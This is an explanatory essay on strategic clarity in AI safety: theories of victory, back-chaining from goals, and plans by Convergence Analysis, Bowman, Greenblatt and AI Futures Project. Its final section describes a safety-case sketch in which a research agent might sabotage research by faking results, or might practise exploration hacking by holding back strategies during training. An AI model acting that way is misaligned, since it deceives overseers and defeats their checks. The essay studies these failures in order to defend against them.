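# Strategic clarity in AI safety: knowing what the work is for and choosing research accordingly

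## What strategic clarity means in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. Strategic clarity means, roughly, knowing how that effort could succeed: what outcome people want, how their work could help bring it about, and what they should therefore do next. Many people in the field think they have too little strategic clarity, and they do not all mean the same thing by the phrase.

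The field has two main branches. Technical alignment researchers look for ways to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers want, even when the systems are far more capable than the designers. AI governance covers the laws, norms, company policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. An essay on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, introduced governance as a new and relatively neglected field. Much of the work in both branches is about transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many people who write about strategy are longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future and so worry most about existential risks, such as human extinction.

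Most researchers can do good work without a theory of what it is for, because others can judge it by whether a proof is valid or an experiment replicates. AI safety researchers also want the arrival of transformative AI to go well, and they count their work a success only if it helps. For example, a paper on a new way to read what a language model represents internally may be correct and original, but whether it makes a catastrophe less likely depends on whether the method still works on more capable models, whether developers adopt it, and whether what they find changes what they release. The paper might also help someone build a dangerous system sooner. A theory of impact is a chain of steps, like those in this example, that leads from a piece of work to a better final outcome.

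People in other applied fields can often use the results of their work to correct it. A hospital, for example, can count the patients who recover. AI safety researchers can't yet observe whether transformative AI turns out well, and by the time they can, it may be too late to choose differently. So they have to reason in advance about how their work will affect the outcome, with little direct feedback.

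### A funder's complaint

Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, explained in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (writing as lukeprog, 2021) why the foundation had struggled since about 2015 to spend on the area as fast as it wanted to. Few people shared its longtermist motives, and fewer still had the skills for governance work. The foundation also didn't know which "intermediate goals" were worth pursuing, or even which would do more good than harm. Research that might settle this was hard to delegate to outsiders, because how people approach a question depends on what they want the answer for.

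An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk from AI" but broader than a single project. One example is slowing AI progress, which might give alignment researchers more time or might let less careful developers take the lead. Not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm is called sign uncertainty, and it is worse than uncertainty about how much good it would do. A charity that distributes malaria nets may not know how many lives each net saves, but it has little doubt that the nets do good.

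Muehlhauser saw that clarity would also ease the shortage of people. A funder that knows a goal is good can pay anyone who pursues it effectively, whatever their motives. Without that knowledge, it has to rely on people who will keep asking whether the goal still makes sense, and Muehlhauser could not find enough of them.

He had spent hundreds of hours discussing candidate goals with other veterans of the field. They agreed on very little, including whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk, and whether anyone could align a broadly superhuman system built with methods like today's. Agreement might even have shrunk over the previous few years, though he acknowledged that there were more veterans by then, and so more views. Agreement had been easier to reach in biosecurity, which the foundation funded from the same longtermist motives. He still thought some AI safety goals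 were clearly worth pursuing, including particular lines of alignment research and wider awareness of how hard it is to gain high assurance that a complex AI system is safe.

One reader, who had experience of helping governments plan for the long term, doubted that the subject was this hard and replied that almost nobody had seriously tried. The reader asked where the lists of plausible goals, the scenario exercises and the comparisons of options were, and offered a goal that had taken little effort to find: the people who will hold influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions when the time comes. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already lean towards its conclusions. Even the reader's goal lacked general support, in some cases because people doubted that it would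 matter much rather than because they feared harm. The exchange doesn't show how much of the trouble came from the subject and how much from a habit of working in private. It also reflects only one funder's experience, from 2021.

The worry is older. Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that "For many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign". Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, who wrote for a research group on existential risk and also used the phrase "strategic clarity", quote this line.

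### Clarity as dividing the problem

Strategic clarity seems to be different from knowing facts such as when transformative AI will arrive, who will build it, and how fast it will improve afterwards. Two everyday cases suggest that a person can have one without the other.

A lottery ticket involves a lot of uncertainty but hardly any confusion. Suppose a ticket costs two dollars and has a one in a hundred million chance of winning fifty million dollars. The buyer doesn't know which numbers will come up, but the average return is fifty cents, so anyone who only wants to make money knows not to buy it. More facts about the drum or the balls wouldn't change that decision unless they let the buyer predict the draw.

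A Rubik's cube presents the opposite problem. A beginner can see every sticker, knows what each turn does and knows what the finished cube looks like, but can't tell whether a given turn has made things better. Solving the cube one colour at a time breaks down after the first face, because almost every move that helps the second face disrupts the first. Working on any face therefore means keeping all the others in mind.

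Out of cases like these comes one definition of strategic clarity in circulation in the field: it is the art of finding sub-problems that interact little or not at all. A little notation shows why that would help. Let *x* be the choice made on one sub-problem, *y* the choice on another, and *V(x, y)* the value of the result. If

*V(x, y) = f(x) + g(y)*,

then the best *x* is the same whatever happens with *y*, and a planner can settle each alone. With ten options on each of three such sub-problems, the planner has thirty options to look at. If the sub-problems interact, there are up to a thousand combinations, and nobody can drop one without knowing what it would be combined with.

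AI strategy seems hard to divide into parts that can be solved separately. For example, it is hard to plan laws separately from company policies, research norms and public opinion, because the best laws depend heavily on what companies and researchers are already doing, and what they should do depends on the law. Even if we could answer every factual question about the future of AI, we would still have to combine the answers into a plan. Separating the technical alignment problem from the strategic one is more promising, since the technical problem needs solving in any case and researchers can mostly work on it separately. The two problems still interact through the alignment tax, which is the extra cost of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one. The higher the tax, the harder it will be to persuade or compel developers to pay it.

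Several techniques for finding good divisions follow from this definition, such as working backwards from the desired outcome.

### Clarity as an account of the problem

In his series of posts *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas (2022) focuses less on the shape of the problem than on what a person or organisation must know about it. He wants a sensible and grounded theory of how action leads to change, detailed enough to show how its parts drive each other, with a clear route to near-term steps. This requires three ingredients.

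Part of strategic clarity is an account of the strategic parameters, the uncertain features of the world on which the best strategy depends. Some are technical, such as when transformative AI will arrive, how fast progress will be once it is near, and whether there will be any warning before dangerous abilities appear. Others are political, such as how policymakers perceive AI, which existing rules will apply to it, and how much the situation resembles a race.

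Another is knowledge of the options, which covers who could act (companies, governments, universities) and what measures they could take, from export controls and treaties to a laboratory's internal policies. It also includes knowing what money and talent are available to push for those measures.

Finally, strategic clarity requires a theory of impact or a theory of victory for ranking the options. A theory of victory describes a lasting good outcome and a plausible way to reach it, while a theory of impact may cover only what one piece of work contributes.

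These ingredients account for both everyday cases. The person looking at the lottery ticket knows the odds, has two options and can rank them. The beginner with the cube knows all the parameters and options but has no theory of which moves lead to the goal. This is similar to the position of a policy expert who knows the AI companies and the available laws thoroughly but cannot say which law to push for.

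Like Maas, Convergence Analysis, the group for which Rozendal and colleagues wrote, breaks the task into parts. It divides strategy research into mapping the possible actions and consequences, constructing strategies out of them, modelling what those strategies would cause, and setting priorities among them. Construction has no obvious counterpart in Maas's ingredients, and it matters to whether clarity needs a problem that can be divided into parts.

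### From values down to implementation

Rozendal and colleagues divide the work of deciding what to do into levels, and a person can be clear about one level and muddled about another. Values research is about what is worth wanting, and it yields a high-level goal such as minimising existential risk. Strategy research is about how best to achieve that goal, for instance how to spread resources over different risks. It produces a plan with narrower goals, such as making the competition to build human-level AI less intense. Tactics research is about how to achieve one of those narrower goals, for instance how the US and Chinese governments could come to trust each other on AI development. Implementation means putting the tactics into practice.

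Each level informs the one below. People who skip strategy still have one, made up of assumptions that nobody has examined. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of the rule "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that". Acting on such rules can do damage in a young field, where few people have tested them. A clumsy approach to policymakers, for example, may make them less willing to listen next time.

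Strategy also helps people judge whether a new fact is important. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of reading about an improved method of writing genes. A reader who knows which parameters matter can ask whether the method changes one of them, but a reader with no strategic picture has no idea whether it should change anything. This is why Rozendal and colleagues add "informing research", which establishes what the world is like, alongside the levels. They also add "improvement research", which refines the methods and concepts that the other kinds use.

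Those who distinguish strategy from tactics describe the split as gradual, and in practice people move between the levels, such as when trying to carry out a plan shows that it rested on a mistake. Still, the levels explain why being excellent at one doesn't reliably predict being good at another. An interpretability researcher (someone who studies the inner workings of AI models) makes this point in the essay *Good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic takes*. The researcher reports that audiences at technical talks often ask for views on the big picture, then give those views more weight than a research record can justify, since strategic thinking requires different skills.

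The levels also show that clarity is relative to a goal. Two organisations with different values could each know exactly what to do and still undo each other's work.

### Clarity, consensus and coherence

That possibility is one reason Maas separates clarity from two conditions people easily confuse with it. One person working alone can have strategic clarity. Strategic consensus exists when nearly everyone in a field shares the same account and roadmap. Strategic coherence requires only that different groups' efforts not seriously undermine one another, even if the groups see the world differently.

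Maas's list of perspectives shows how far the field is from consensus. It has fourteen named entries and a blank one for any he missed. "Partisans" would pick one developer and help it build transformative AI safely and before anyone else. "Coalitional" thinkers want a joint programme to avoid a race. Those who favour "containing" hope to delay or prevent the technology. "Path-setting" means regulating today's AI in ways that set good precedents.

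A commenter on the list identified with ten of the entries and argued that people should more or less pursue all the ways to make the future go better. Maas largely agreed. Given the uncertainty, he thought a portfolio of approaches was probably better than a single consensus view. But he added that some approaches become more worth pursuing than others as people grow more confident about what kind of future is coming, and that some approaches interfere with each other. For example, one camp wants to talk openly to policymakers about artificial general intelligence, while others would rather keep the subject out of the conversation. Helping one company win a race may also hurt the prospects of a joint programme. A field that pursues every approach can therefore lack coherence, even if each effort looks sensible.

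Consensus would remove such conflicts, but if the shared account were mistaken, the whole field would make the same mistake. A funder also does not have to wait for consensus. Muehlhauser noted that Open Philanthropy did not need experts to agree before it felt clear enough to commit large sums. He took the lack of agreement as a sign that the underlying questions were unresolved. Persistent disagreement among informed people does suggest that clarity is scarce, but agreement is weaker evidence of clarity, since it may only mean that they all read the same things.

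### Being clear and being wrong

Suppose that in 2021 an organisation had good grounds to expect the decisive years for AI to begin around 2055. That date fits Muehlhauser's guess at the time that such a period, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. The organisation decided to train young officials, who would be senior by 2055. It had an account of the parameters, had compared its options, and could explain how the training would lead to better decisions. If the decisive years begin in 2030, the organisation was wrong, but it seems odd to say that it was therefore confused.

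Both definitions allow someone to have clarity and still be wrong. A lottery player who misreads the odds by a factor of a thousand gets a simple problem wrong. Maas asks for a grounded account, which need not be a true one. The definitions are right to allow this, because if clarity required truth, nobody could tell whether they had it until the outcome was known, and it couldn't help them choose.

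But there has to be some standard, or any confident person would qualify. The feeling of having escaped a muddle is weak evidence, because someone who divides a problem along a distinction that isn't real will feel the same relief as someone who divides it well. The essay *Strategy is the Deconfusion of Action* borrows the term "deconfusion" from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which uses it for reaching the point where one can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. The essay holds that strategy does the same for action. This is an appealing description of the aim, but it gives no way to tell whether someone has stopped being confused or has only stopped noticing. That is why the word "grounded" matters. The account must rest on reasons and evidence that others can examine, and it should be possible to say what would count against it.

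At the other extreme, the standard can be impossible to meet. Rozendal and colleagues list six things one would know with strategic clarity: who the relevant actors are, what actions are available, how the future might develop from those actions, which sequences of actions make good plans, how to prioritize among those plans, and that one has missed no important consideration. Nobody will ever know the last, but they use the list as an ideal to measure how far one is from full clarity, which makes clarity a matter of degree.

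An account can also be clear without assuming one particular future. Stein-Perlman (2023), in AI Impacts' *Framing AI strategy*, suggests that strategists aim for a "playbook", something like a function that takes observations about the world and returns a plan. Maas gave a small example when he described what he tentatively leaned towards doing in different cases, without claiming to know which one holds. By default he would pursue a mixture of research, network-building, flexible institutions and work on existing systems. He would switch to policies and engineering aimed directly at transformative AI if it looked extremely close and the chances of aligning it reasonably good, and to containment if alignment looked very unlikely to succeed.

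### Problems that do not divide

The idea that clarity consists in finding separable sub-problems is partly right. The usual beginner's method for the Rubik's cube divides the puzzle by layer rather than by colour, using memorised sequences of turns that disturb the finished layers and then restore them. A strategist who finds a problem unmanageable may have divided it in the wrong way, like someone trying to solve the cube one colour at a time.

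That is too narrow as a definition, however. The lottery ticket was the model of a clear decision because it is small enough to judge at a glance, and it has no real sub-problems. Dividing a large problem is one way to bring it down to that size. Someone who copies the turns from a solving program also knows what to do next, without dividing anything.

Some interactions between measures are also worth keeping. Convergence Analysis gives the example of three measures in biosecurity: paying for doctorates, recruiting senior researchers, and putting experts in touch with policymakers. Together they may achieve more than the sum of their separate effects, and their order matters. A planner who scored them one at a time would miss this, so the group recommends building packages first and then comparing them. A defender of the narrower definition could answer that bundling interacting measures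 is itself a way of dividing the problem, which is partly right. But the packages still compete for the same people and money, so choosing between them requires ranking whole packages.

BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, had a similar difficulty when it tried to plan for the field. It found it surprisingly hard to make even a good initial list of risks, or to come up with scenarios that interact significantly with one another. It still advises planners to look for measures that block several risks at once, such as governing computing power, which is relevant to both misuse and the speed of development. Someone who had divided the field neatly by type of risk would tend to undervalue such measures.

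Separability also may not be enough to decide what to work on. The split between technical alignment and governance is one of the clearest available, but a newcomer who fully accepts it still doesn't know which of the two to choose, or which problem within it. Rozendal and colleagues report that Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubted that anyone could yet name the field's core problems in a form "precise enough and modular enough" to focus on. In the meantime, he advised people to get a feel for the research landscape rather than hunt for the single most valuable problem. This gave them a reasoned next step even though the field had not yet been divided up.

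Maas's ingredients are therefore the better foundation, though they include more than is needed to make a decision. No one has a detailed model of every parameter or a list of every option, and the lottery player does well without knowing how the machine mixes the balls. Researchers need to settle only the questions whose answers would change their choice. If slowing AI progress looked good under one plausible date for transformative AI and harmful under another, they would have to address the date. But if the same project comes out best under both, they can start on it without knowing the date. Strategic clarity is a grounded account of the problem, the options and how they lead to the goal, sufficient to choose what to do next.

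## Describing the outcome to aim for

"Make AI safe" is too vague a goal for judging plans, because people who share it can disagree about which outcomes are good. Suppose the US and China agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Someone who wants superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) never to exist would see the cap as most of a victory. Someone who wants people to build it carefully within ten years would ask when the cap would end. Someone who thinks that spreading powerful AI widely is the best protection might see the cap as a defeat.

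In *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, Convergence Analysis proposes that people who work on governance aim for "existential security", a state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is close to zero and stays there permanently, or at least until people have had time to decide carefully what comes next. It calls such a state an "endgame", and a theory of victory adds a strategy for reaching it. The endgame only has to leave people alive and free to work out what they want, so it doesn't have to be a utopia.

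The essay argues for a positive goal partly because working towards one good outcome may be easier than fending off misuse, loss of control and every other danger separately. Similarly, a chess beginner will find it easier to learn one solid arrangement of pieces that they can set up in most games than to memorise every opening trap. Fighting one danger at a time may also make another worse. For example, locking all advanced AI in a single guarded laboratory would make misuse by outsiders harder, but it would give whoever runs the laboratory a great deal of power.

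### The criteria

An end state has to be secure, which Convergence Analysis roughly quantifies as an expected time of several hundred or several thousand years until an existential catastrophe from AI. The end state also has to keep options open. A world government that used AI surveillance to stop all dangerous research might be very secure, but if nobody could ever change it, its founders' mistakes would be permanent.

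The strategy for reaching the outcome has to be plausible, which rules out a plan where every major AI company immediately and voluntarily stops work. It also has to include actions people can take. AI research might hit an unforeseen technical barrier and never get past it, but hoping for this gives nobody anything to work on.

Finally, the whole theory should hold up across the plausible combinations of strategic parameters, such as when transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to align. Hardly any single plan could do that, so the essay allows a set of conditional plans, much like Stein-Perlman's playbook. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* shows why a single path is fragile. It identifies eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. Alternatives improve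 the odds considerably, since a condition with three independent ways of coming true, each with a 50% chance, holds 88% of the time.

These criteria are demanding enough that Convergence Analysis doesn't accept mutually assured destruction as existential security, even though many people credit it for the fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Its reason is that the threat of destroying any attacker in return works only as long as the nuclear powers behave roughly like rational agents.

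### How long is lasting?

Small yearly risks add up. Let *r₁* be the chance of a catastrophe in the first year, *r₂* the chance in the second year if the first was safe, and so on. The chance of a catastrophe within *T* years is then

*P(T) = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_T)*.

With a constant risk of 1% a year, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a century, and it keeps climbing towards certainty. If the risk starts at 1% and falls smoothly so that it halves every ten years, the total over all time is only about 14%. (If it stays level for each ten years and then drops by half, the total is about 18%.)

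| Yearly risk | Chance of catastrophe in the first century | Chance of catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1%, constant | 10% | 100% |
| 1%, halving smoothly every ten years | 14% | 14% |

The middle row has an expected time to failure of 1,000 years, so it meets Convergence Analysis's standard. But catastrophe is still certain eventually, and after about 150 years the row's total risk exceeds that of the falling path, which started out ten times as dangerous. At the lower end of the standard, an expected time of 300 years means a 28% chance of catastrophe in the first century, which few people would call negligible. The long-run outcome depends on whether the risk keeps falling, and an average time to failure doesn't measure that.

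The essay considers a related objection, that risk management never ends and nobody should expect the risk to become negligible. Convergence Analysis answers that any existential risk that stays above a negligible level makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. That is right if the yearly risk never drops below some fixed level above zero. But people who manage a risk may get better at it over time, and then the yearly risks can add up to a small total even though none is ever zero.

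Near-zero risk therefore seems a reasonable standard for the final stable state, but not for the steps leading to it. A 1% annual risk adds up to about a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years. That is terrible, but it could still be the best choice if the ten years produced a lasting solution and the alternatives were worse. Waiting also has downsides, because advanced AI might help against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Continuing risk management is enough in the meantime, provided that the people doing it can say what will eventually bring the risk down.

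### Three candidates

Convergence Analysis describes three possible theories of victory and doesn't choose between them. (Longer menus exist, such as the nine strategic visions of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.)

A moratorium would be an international ban on developing AI beyond some threshold. If it held, it would be secure almost by definition, and humanity could lift it later. The main objection is that it probably wouldn't hold. A country that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat as well. Nuclear weapons have one use, but AI could also bring better medicine and faster growth, so countries would give up much more by accepting a ban on it. Governments have mostly kept nuclear weapons from spreading since the Cold War, but have had less success getting rid of them.

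This is harder still because the ban has to last. Policing large data centres might be enough for a ban of ten or twenty years, but a permanent ban would have to cope with better algorithms, which let people do the same training with less hardware, and might eventually have to cover personal computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose proposal the essay quotes, would keep lowering the permitted amount of computing power for this reason, and would have governments bomb a rogue data centre if they had to. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* raises the same difficulty for any plan that avoids superintelligent agents instead of learning to handle them. Humanity is already avoiding the problem because nobody has built such agents yet, but unless people avoid it forever, they will eventually have to handle it or fail.

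A single controlled enforcer, which the essay calls an "AI Leviathan", would use transformative AI to stop anyone else from building it. Several countries might set it up together, or the first developer might impose it. Soon after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell suggested a similar approach to nuclear weapons, in which the United States could use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, with one or two short wars if necessary. Albert Einstein thought that even the least destructive such victory would leave Western Europe in ruins.

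An enforcer would avoid the weakness of a moratorium, but only if its makers can control it, and a mistake in its design might be impossible to undo. Convergence Analysis says that the enforcer isn't worth it if the first transformative system is more likely to have bad goals than an ordinary moratorium is to succeed. This looks like the wrong comparison, because the moratorium's chance of success should be compared with the chance that the system has good goals. If the first system has a 30% chance of having bad goals and a moratorium has a 20% chance of succeeding, the essay's rule favors the moratorium, even though the enforcer has up to a 70% chance of working. Even the corrected comparison leaves out what happens after a failure. People can try something else if a moratorium collapses, but probably not if an enforcer acts against them.

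Defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity, so that defence stays ahead of attack. No technology would be ruled out permanently, but some would have to wait. The main objection is that the market doesn't make companies develop defensive technologies first. Governments could pay for defensive research and ban some offensive technologies, but it is often hard to tell in advance which technologies will be defensive and which offensive. If the plan requires countries to slow offensive AI together, it faces the same problem as a moratorium. Convergence Analysis thinks defensive acceleration might work better alongside another theory than alone.

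Someone who can't choose between theories of victory can still use them to compare projects. Raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening governance organisations would probably help with several theories, so the essay favours that kind of work when no theory is clearly best. If little such work exists, the essay suggests backing one theory or a few compatible ones.

### A checklist for one developer

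A goal can describe what one organisation has to get done, rather than an end state for the whole world, which most people can't bring about. *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024) sets goals of this kind for the AI company Anthropic, where Sam Bowman led a technical safety research group. It presents his own view at the time, not a company commitment. It defines transformative AI as a system that could replace a person in any job that can be done remotely, and it divides the goals into three periods according to how capable the company's best models are.

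The list is by far the longest for the period before transformative AI. Anthropic had to stay close to the frontier, subject to safety constraints. Bowman called this perhaps the top priority because he thought the company could contribute little without access to the newest models. Anthropic also had to align early transformative systems well enough to get a lot of useful research out of them. It needed outside safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a model was trying to cause it, security against the theft of models, and preparations for a pause.

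Many of these goals lead towards what Bowman called safety cases, reports giving evidence that a system is safe under particular circumstances. He suggested that the company keep a few best-guess drafts and choose technical safety work by how likely it was to supply something a draft needed. Researchers can use this concrete test to rank two projects, which a phrase like "existential security" doesn't help them do.

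In the second period, human-level AI systems would do much of the remaining safety research. By the end of that period, the company would need a complete solution either to the core problems of alignment or to something nearly as hard that also ruled out a catastrophic loss of control. Bowman deliberately left the list empty for the third period, when AI is broadly superhuman, because he expected the important decisions to have been made by then. He thought the company should help pass any major decisions it still faced to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well.

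Leaving the list empty is a sensible limit on what a company should decide, but it means the checklist is not a theory of victory. Anthropic could complete every item and the world could still end up insecure, for instance because another developer had done none of them. The checklist also assumes that someone will build transformative AI soon anyway, in which case staying close to the frontier makes sense. Someone working for a moratorium may see a careful company that keeps pushing the frontier as part of the problem.

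### A plan for each level of political will

How much a developer or government can do depends on how seriously other people take the danger. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) describes levels of resources and support for safety within AI companies. If every developer operated at the most cautious level, the overall risk would be minimal, but he thinks competition will probably keep developers from meeting that standard.

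In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, turned this kind of variation into a set of plans labelled A to D. According to *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, Plan D is for roughly today's world, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. At the other end, Plan A is for a world with a strong, enforced international agreement to slow AI development. Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, and later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%.

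These figures are one person's judgements, not measurements, as the change from 7% to 19% shows. They still help show what would have to be true for a project to be worthwhile. On the later figures, a campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely, in a world otherwise headed for Plan D, would cut the takeover risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. We could then compare the campaign with a technical project that would help only under Plan D, if anyone had a decent estimate of what either would achieve.

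Sorting plans this way makes the goal realistic for each set of circumstances. But the head of CeSIA objects that it treats political will as fixed when people can change it. A safety researcher at a company may have to take political will as given, but an advocacy group's job is to raise it. CeSIA does this kind of advocacy, as its head acknowledges, but the objection still seems right. Conditional plans are more useful if they also cover how to get from one condition to a better one.

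The most detailed description so far of the best case is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), which Greenblatt co-wrote. It depicts a deal between the US and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo gave four principles behind the deal: buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

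Reversibility here is meant to limit the harm if the agreement doesn't last. Computing power keeps growing during a slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race could restart with ten or a hundred times as much and go even faster than before. The countries would therefore arrange that, if the deal broke down, they would destroy the data centres built since it began, returning them roughly to where they started. Convergence Analysis asks for an end state that lasts, but a temporary arrangement can be worth having if its failure leaves people no worse off.

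By the essay's criteria, the plan is very good as a guide to action but rather poor on plausibility and safety. Its authors gave it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo cited a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He defends it by arguing that every alternative is worse. Its authors may not all agree on how it compares, since one of them replied to AI Futures Project readers that Plan S, a much longer halt, was a serious proposal and might even be better.

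Because the plan states its goals, critics can say exactly what they object to. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* separates reasons to think the plan would fail to meet those goals from reasons to think it would destroy things the critic cares about. More evidence about how to verify a treaty might settle an objection of the first kind, but not one of the second kind, which is a disagreement about values.

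### Planning without a precedent

One reader of Convergence Analysis's essay rejected the whole approach, arguing that military theories of victory come from studying what failed in past wars and that AI offers nothing comparable to study. The chess example has the same weakness. A beginner can trust a standard opening because other people have tried it in many games, but strategies for AI have no such track record.

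Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for AI, but the two differ greatly. Nuclear weapons don't pursue goals of their own, thieves can't copy them like a computer file, and they can't shield a country from a weapon already on its way. No one carried out the early proposals for world government or a permanent American monopoly, so the history is better evidence of why such plans fail to start than of how they would work. The reader's objection is a good reason to treat any theory of victory as provisional, and to prefer one that includes a fallback in case it is wrong.

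An end state is worth describing because it guides choices even when unstated, just as an unexamined strategy does. A developer racing to stay at the frontier and a campaigner who wants to shut down frontier development each have an outcome in mind, and leaving it unstated makes mistakes in it harder for others to notice.

*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* takes a more moderate position. It recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects that also succeed commercially or technically, and information security, and holds that working on these is about as much of a plan as anyone needs for now. That may well be true of information security, since hardly any theory of victory gets better when thieves can steal the most dangerous models. But by the playbook's own account, careful AI projects are highly controversial, and many of its readers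 assume they do more harm than good. Anyone deciding whether to join one has to think about how the race it takes part in is supposed to end.

Whether a researcher should publish a finding can depend on which plan they are working toward. Under the deal in *AI 2040*, companies would have to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could check for danger and other countries could catch up. One reader instead wanted legal penalties for spreading new ideas about AI, for fear that somebody would find a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Both plans are meant to slow AI development, but a researcher who discovered such a method would have to publish it under the first and keep it secret under the second.

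## Working back from the outcome to a research problem

Back-chaining is a way for researchers who have chosen an outcome to find a problem they can work on now. They start from the outcome and repeatedly ask what would have to happen first, until they reach such a problem.

Planners can also start by listing everything that might go wrong and looking for ways to block it, but the lists soon become unmanageable. When BlueDot tried this, about five risks turned into some 25 scenarios and 125 steps, with potentially thousands of measures that were extremely difficult to combine into a strategy. BlueDot got a clearer direction from five milestones on the way to a good outcome. The first is that controlling transformative AI becomes technically possible, and the second is that developers deploy only systems they can control. Even these milestones don't follow a strict order, because a struggle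 over who holds power could break out while developers are still trying to coordinate.

### The procedure

A traveller who wants to be in Tokyo on 1 May has to board a plane by 30 April, which takes a valid passport, which means renewing an expired one in March. Someone who started with the packing might notice this too late. The steps for a research project are similar:

1. State the outcome precisely enough that people could tell whether it had happened.
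2. Ask what would have to be true just before it.
3. Ask the same about each answer, until one of them is something a researcher could start on.
4. Find the weakest link.
5. Name who would use the result, and by when they would need it.
6. Say what finding would end the project.

The outcome in the first step should be much narrower than "AI is safe", such as "The AI agents that do research for this company do not sabotage it".

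The most useful steps to identify when working backward are those that every route to the outcome must pass through, like boarding the plane. Such a step divides the problem into getting ready for it and taking it. Most outcomes need several things at once, so the chain of steps usually branches. A branch can stop at a question that someone could start on now, if they could also tell when they had answered it. Recognizing an answer may require a measurable stand-in for the real goal, like the proxy tasks that a Google DeepMind team adopted for its interpretability research.

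A black-box assumption helps check whether the branches are separate. The researcher imagines a magic box that solves one branch and asks whether the rest becomes easier. A box that correctly placed half the pieces of a jigsaw would be very useful, but one that correctly placed half the squares of a Rubik's cube would not, because the next few turns would move them again. If the rest gets easier no matter how the box works, one team can try to build the box while another works as if it already existed.

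Two related ideas help a researcher find the weakest link. A dominating term is a sub-problem that largely determines the outcome, so a planner can ignore everything else for now. A limiting factor is the link whose improvement would raise the result most now. A bakery with one small oven can't sell more bread by buying more flour, but once it has a second oven, it may run short of flour. The limiting factor changes as people make progress, so a researcher has to look for it again from time to time.

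The last two steps are easy to skip, but they matter because good research can go unused, and a method that a company needs before it trains a model is worth much less afterwards. Before starting a project, the researcher should also write down what would end it, because people who have spent a year on something can usually find a reason to continue.

### A safety case for an AI researcher

One of the most detailed public examples of this reasoning comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) asked what a developer would have to show before it could trust a slightly superhuman AI system to do AI research.

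A safety case, like those Bowman wanted Anthropic to draft, is a step-by-step argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe in its setting. Several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases, or something like them, for future models. A sketch outlines such an argument for a system that doesn't exist yet, so many of its details are guesses. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) defends the guessing on the grounds that flaws are easier to find in a detailed sketch than in a high-level argument.

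In the sketch, an AI company keeps a research agent in an offline data centre. The agent works for perhaps twelve hours on a problem that would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results, and people can't detect it because the agent is better at the work than they are.

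The company tries to prevent this by training the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and training rewards whichever one a judge picks as the winner. The company hopes that a debater as capable as its opponent can point out flaws a person would miss. To save time, the debaters follow only one disputed point at each stage, until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

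Buhl and colleagues break their top claim, that the agent will not cause unacceptable harm, into four claims that must all hold. The table lists each claim with one of the gaps in the argument for it.

| What must be true | What is missing | A problem to work on |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | Evidence that the agent didn't hold back during training | Train models to hold back, then try to detect it |
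| Playing well means giving correct answers nearly all the time | Good rules for the debate, and reliable judges | Prove what the rules guarantee, and measure the judges' errors |
| The agent stays about as accurate once it is in use | A sound way to keep training it on its real work | Decide what counts as one "action" to reward |
| A few mistakes cannot do serious harm | Grounds for thinking that sabotage takes many bad actions | Estimate how many it would take |

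### Following the claims down

Playing well here means that the two debaters are close to an equilibrium, where neither could expect to do better by changing how it plays. Training might settle without getting close to one. Buhl and colleagues guess that the most likely cause would be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might hide a strong kind of counterargument from people by never using it.

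The company therefore needs evidence that the agent hasn't passed up large rewards in this way. Buhl and colleagues called this a major gap because nobody knew how to get strong evidence of it, but they suggested some things to try. One was to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. A team could try this on models it had deliberately trained to hold back, so the chain that began with "no sabotage" has led to an experiment that people can run.

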